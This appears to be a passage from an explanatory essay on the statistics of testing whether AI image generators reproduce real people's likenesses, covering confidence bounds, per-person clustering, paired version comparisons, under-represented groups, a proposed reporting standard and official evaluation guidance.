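*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also addresses how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. In likeness tests, the equivalent concern is how thoroughly the judge detects forbidden pictures. If the judge misses 20% of them, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If it misses nearly all forbidden pictures of a certain kind, the test provides almost no evidence about that kind, no matter how many attempts the test includes.

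Each group's bound depends only on that group's attempts. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three separately to age and gender subgroups in drug trials. If the 300 attempts covered six groups equally, each group had 50, and any one group's failure rate could be as high as 6%.

### Many pictures of few people

The rule of three applies only when attempts are independent. Twenty pictures of one person aren't, because a model will probably draw her face repeatedly if it has learned it and miss it every time if it hasn't. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the within-person correlation. This is 0 when the outcomes for one person's pictures are no more alike than those for pictures of different people, and 1 when each person's pictures either all pass or all fail.

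*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard adjustment, which in a likeness test becomes

effective number of images = total images / (1 + (images per person − 1) × correlation)

If a test uses 20 images of each of 50 people, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 images provide as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149, independent images. The table compares other designs with the same correlation.

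| People | Images of each | Total images | Equivalent independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 165 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Spreading the original 1,000 images over 200 people instead of 50 triples the information, while making ten times as many images of the same 50 people adds almost none.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. In education research, correlations within groups such as classes typically range from 0.01 to 0.10, and a value of 0.05 would make the 1,000 images equivalent to about 513 independent images. A higher value seems reasonable for named celebrities, because whether the model has learned a celebrity's face affects every picture of that person. The correlation could be lower for uploaded photographs.

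If 10% of the 1,000 images of 50 people fail, treating the images as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 12%. Using the effective number of 149 makes the standard error 2.6 times as large and widens the interval to about 5% to 15%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports similar increases for language models. Allowing for clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

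Correlation between pictures of the same person weakens small tests of concept erasure the most. Farashah and colleagues' largest celebrity test used 250 pictures of ten erased people. If the correlation is 0.3, those pictures provide about as much information as 30 independent ones.

Testers can usually avoid assuming how strongly results for the same person are correlated by keeping each person's results together when they calculate the margin of error. One method is to draw people at random from the test, with replacement, keep all the pictures of each, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the failure rate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in the same way because it asks each one in several paraphrases. If a likeness test uses the same prompts for everybody, its results also cluster by prompt,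 so resampling only people can still make the margin too narrow.

The method doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because the results then contain no information about the correlation, so the tester has to assume a value. With no failures in 1,000 images, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% if the images are independent and about 2% if they provide only as much information as 149 independent images.

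### Comparing two versions

The most informative way to test whether an update made a product safer is to run the same prompts on both versions and compare the results prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for any version, and pairing the results keeps differences in difficulty from obscuring the update's effect.

In the invented example below, the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new version on 10. The two cases differ only in whether the versions tend to fail on the same prompts.

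| | Mostly the same prompts | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions fail | 8 | 0 |
| Only the old version fails | 12 | 20 |
| Only the new version fails | 2 | 10 |
| Fall in the failure rate, in percentage points | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% confidence interval for the fall | 0.3 to 1.7 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| p-value, exact McNemar test | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The McNemar test uses only the prompts on which the versions disagree. If the versions are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A split of 12 to 2 would then be unlikely, and a split of 20 to 10 less so. If the tester had used a separate set of 1,000 prompts for each version, the interval would have been −0.1 to 2.1 in both cases.

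Pairing also helps outside groups that repeat a test months later, as the Brennan Center did in October, provided they keep the earlier prompts and results. The tester should run the old version twice. If 12 prompts change from failure to success between two runs of the same version, a similar change after an update is weak evidence that the update had an effect.

OpenAI used the exact McNemar test in its September card and found no significant difference in the rate of unsafe pictures between Images 2.0 and either new version. That doesn't show that the versions are equally safe. In the political category, the rounded percentages fit a set of about 282 prompts, with three unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 and one from the new version called Sunburst. The exact test can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless the two versions get different results on at least six prompts. Even if Sunburst had produced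 no unsafe pictures, the results would have differed on only three prompts and the p-value would have been 0.25, so no improvement could have been significant. A rise from three unsafe pictures to eight wouldn't have been significant either if the original three prompts kept failing, because the results would have differed on only five prompts.

Statistically significant results also need careful interpretation. OpenAI marked differences with p-values below 0.05 without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Its tables compare two new versions with the old one on three outcomes, overall and in nine categories, which makes 60 comparisons. If nothing had changed, up to three on average could appear significant by chance.

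*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting a confidence interval for the difference, which is more informative than a verdict of significant or not. To show that an update did no harm, the developer should decide before the test how large a rise in the failure rate would be acceptable. If the limit is 0.5 percentage points and the interval runs from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 1.1, the change isn't significant, but the rise could still exceed the limit, so the test hasn't shown that the update is safe enough.

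### Who is missing from the tests

All these calculations assume that the people in the test resemble the people the claim is about. Public tests rely heavily on celebrities.

*NAMESAKES* covers a wider range of fame than most, but it leaves out most of the world. Alper and colleagues considered only people whose English Wikipedia page had a standard information box and at least ten views. Requiring a usable, freely licensed photograph then cut a sample of about 2,000 people to 1,269, of whom 757 were men. "Fame" here means fame among English Wikipedia readers, so an actor known to millions of people in Indonesia could count as obscure or be missing. The researchers also don't account for people who have changed their names or whose appearance has changed dramatically.

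Tests on small groups of people prove very little about reliability. Even if a model draws none of the people in a group recognisably, it might still be able to draw similar people that way. The next table gives the largest share of similar people for whom this could be true.

| Group in *NAMESAKES* | People | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| White | 938 | 0.3% |
| Black | 73 | 4% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 45 | 6% |
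| Indigenous | 3 | 63% |

Private people are missing from test sets almost by definition. Recruiting volunteers would partly fix this, and it is the obvious way to test edits of uploaded photographs, since most victims of Grok's edits were private people. Testing how well models protect moderately famous people, such as regional politicians, television presenters and influencers, is harder, but a tester could sample them from local election records, broadcasters' staff pages and follower counts on social networks in several languages.

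An average can also hide the people most at risk. Suppose a test of 100 celebrities finds an average failure rate of 2%. Every celebrity might have a rate of 2%, or two might have a rate of 100% and the other 98 a rate of 0%. Or 90 people in one group might have a rate of 1% and ten in another a rate of 11%. Publishing the spread of results across people would distinguish these cases.

The worst individual results are partly luck. If all 100 celebrities have a true failure rate of 2% and the tester makes 20 pictures of each, about six of them will have two or more failures, an apparent rate of at least 10%. The tester should make new pictures of those people before concluding that the model protects them less well than the others.

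### A proposed reporting standard

This table is a proposed short reporting standard for likeness tests, based on the points above. No standards body has adopted it. The last column shows how a tester might fill it in for an invented test of swimsuit edits.

| Item | What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Route | How the face reached the model, and which routes the test left out | Uploaded photographs in the phone app; typed names not tested |
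| People | How many, how the tester chose them and how well known they are | 300 adult volunteers from five countries, none with a Wikipedia page |
| Misuse | The requests that count as harmful, and under whose rules | Swimsuit edits after the user says the person objects; the company's rules of 1 November |
| Attempts | Attempts per person, whether testers could adapt, and the result with its margin of error | Up to 10 each, reworded after refusals; 9 of 300 people exposed (3%, interval 1.6% to 5.6%) |
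| Judge | Who or what judged the pictures, and its measured errors | A vision-language model; missed 8% of forbidden pictures and wrongly flagged 0.5% of others |
| Groups | The result and number of people for each group | 6 of 150 women and 3 of 150 men; results by age and ancestry attached |
| Over-refusal | The share of matching permitted requests that the product refused | 4% of 600 harmless edits of the same photographs |
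| Version and date | The product, mode, settings and days of the test | Version 2.1, default settings, 3–7 November 2026 |

The example counts people instead of pictures, so repeated pictures of one person don't make the result look more precise than it is. Readers can use the judge's error rates to correct the 3%. The difference between women and men is too small to draw a conclusion from, but publishing the counts lets others combine them with results from a later test.

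### How it compares with official guidance

Official guidance supports much of the statistical part of this proposal, but most of that guidance is about language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. The Princeton researchers note that the draft also suggests evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items alongside averages. They want NIST to add variation between repeated runs and worst outcomes to these recommendations, and both matter for likenesses. In early December 2026, NIST's list of announcements did not include a final version of the guide.

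The most recent international guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), does not cover safeguard tests. Ten network members worked on it, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. It tells evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring and to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. But it excludes red-teaming, automated tests of refusals and the interpretation of results, which are central to a likeness test. In August, NIST (2026) announced a broader draft framework, TEVV-Athlon, which it intends evaluators to adapt to many kinds of AI, including models that handle both text and images.

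Standards for biometrics, the technology of recognising people by their bodies, give more guidance on sample size. ISO/IEC's (2006) standard on biometric testing covered the uncertainty of error rates, including the rule of three and a "rule of 30". Under the rule of 30, a tester who has seen at least 30 independent errors can be about 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. At a failure rate of 1.64%, seeing 30 errors takes about 1,830 independent attempts. A second edition, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), has replaced the 2006 standard. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, covers the number of test subjects, their age and gender, and what laboratories must report. These documents suit the face recogniser and the consent check in a likeness test,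 but they were not designed for deciding whether a picture of a recognisable person is abusive.

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything, because a list of the people a model draws most reliably, or of the prompts that got past its filters, would help abusers. Alper and colleagues warn that their method could be misused in this way. Published prompts can also end up in training data, and a model may then do better on them than on new prompts. A developer could publish the spread of results without names and give the names, prompts and pictures to an outside auditor in confidence. None of the eight items in the proposed standard requires naming a person or printing a prompt that works.
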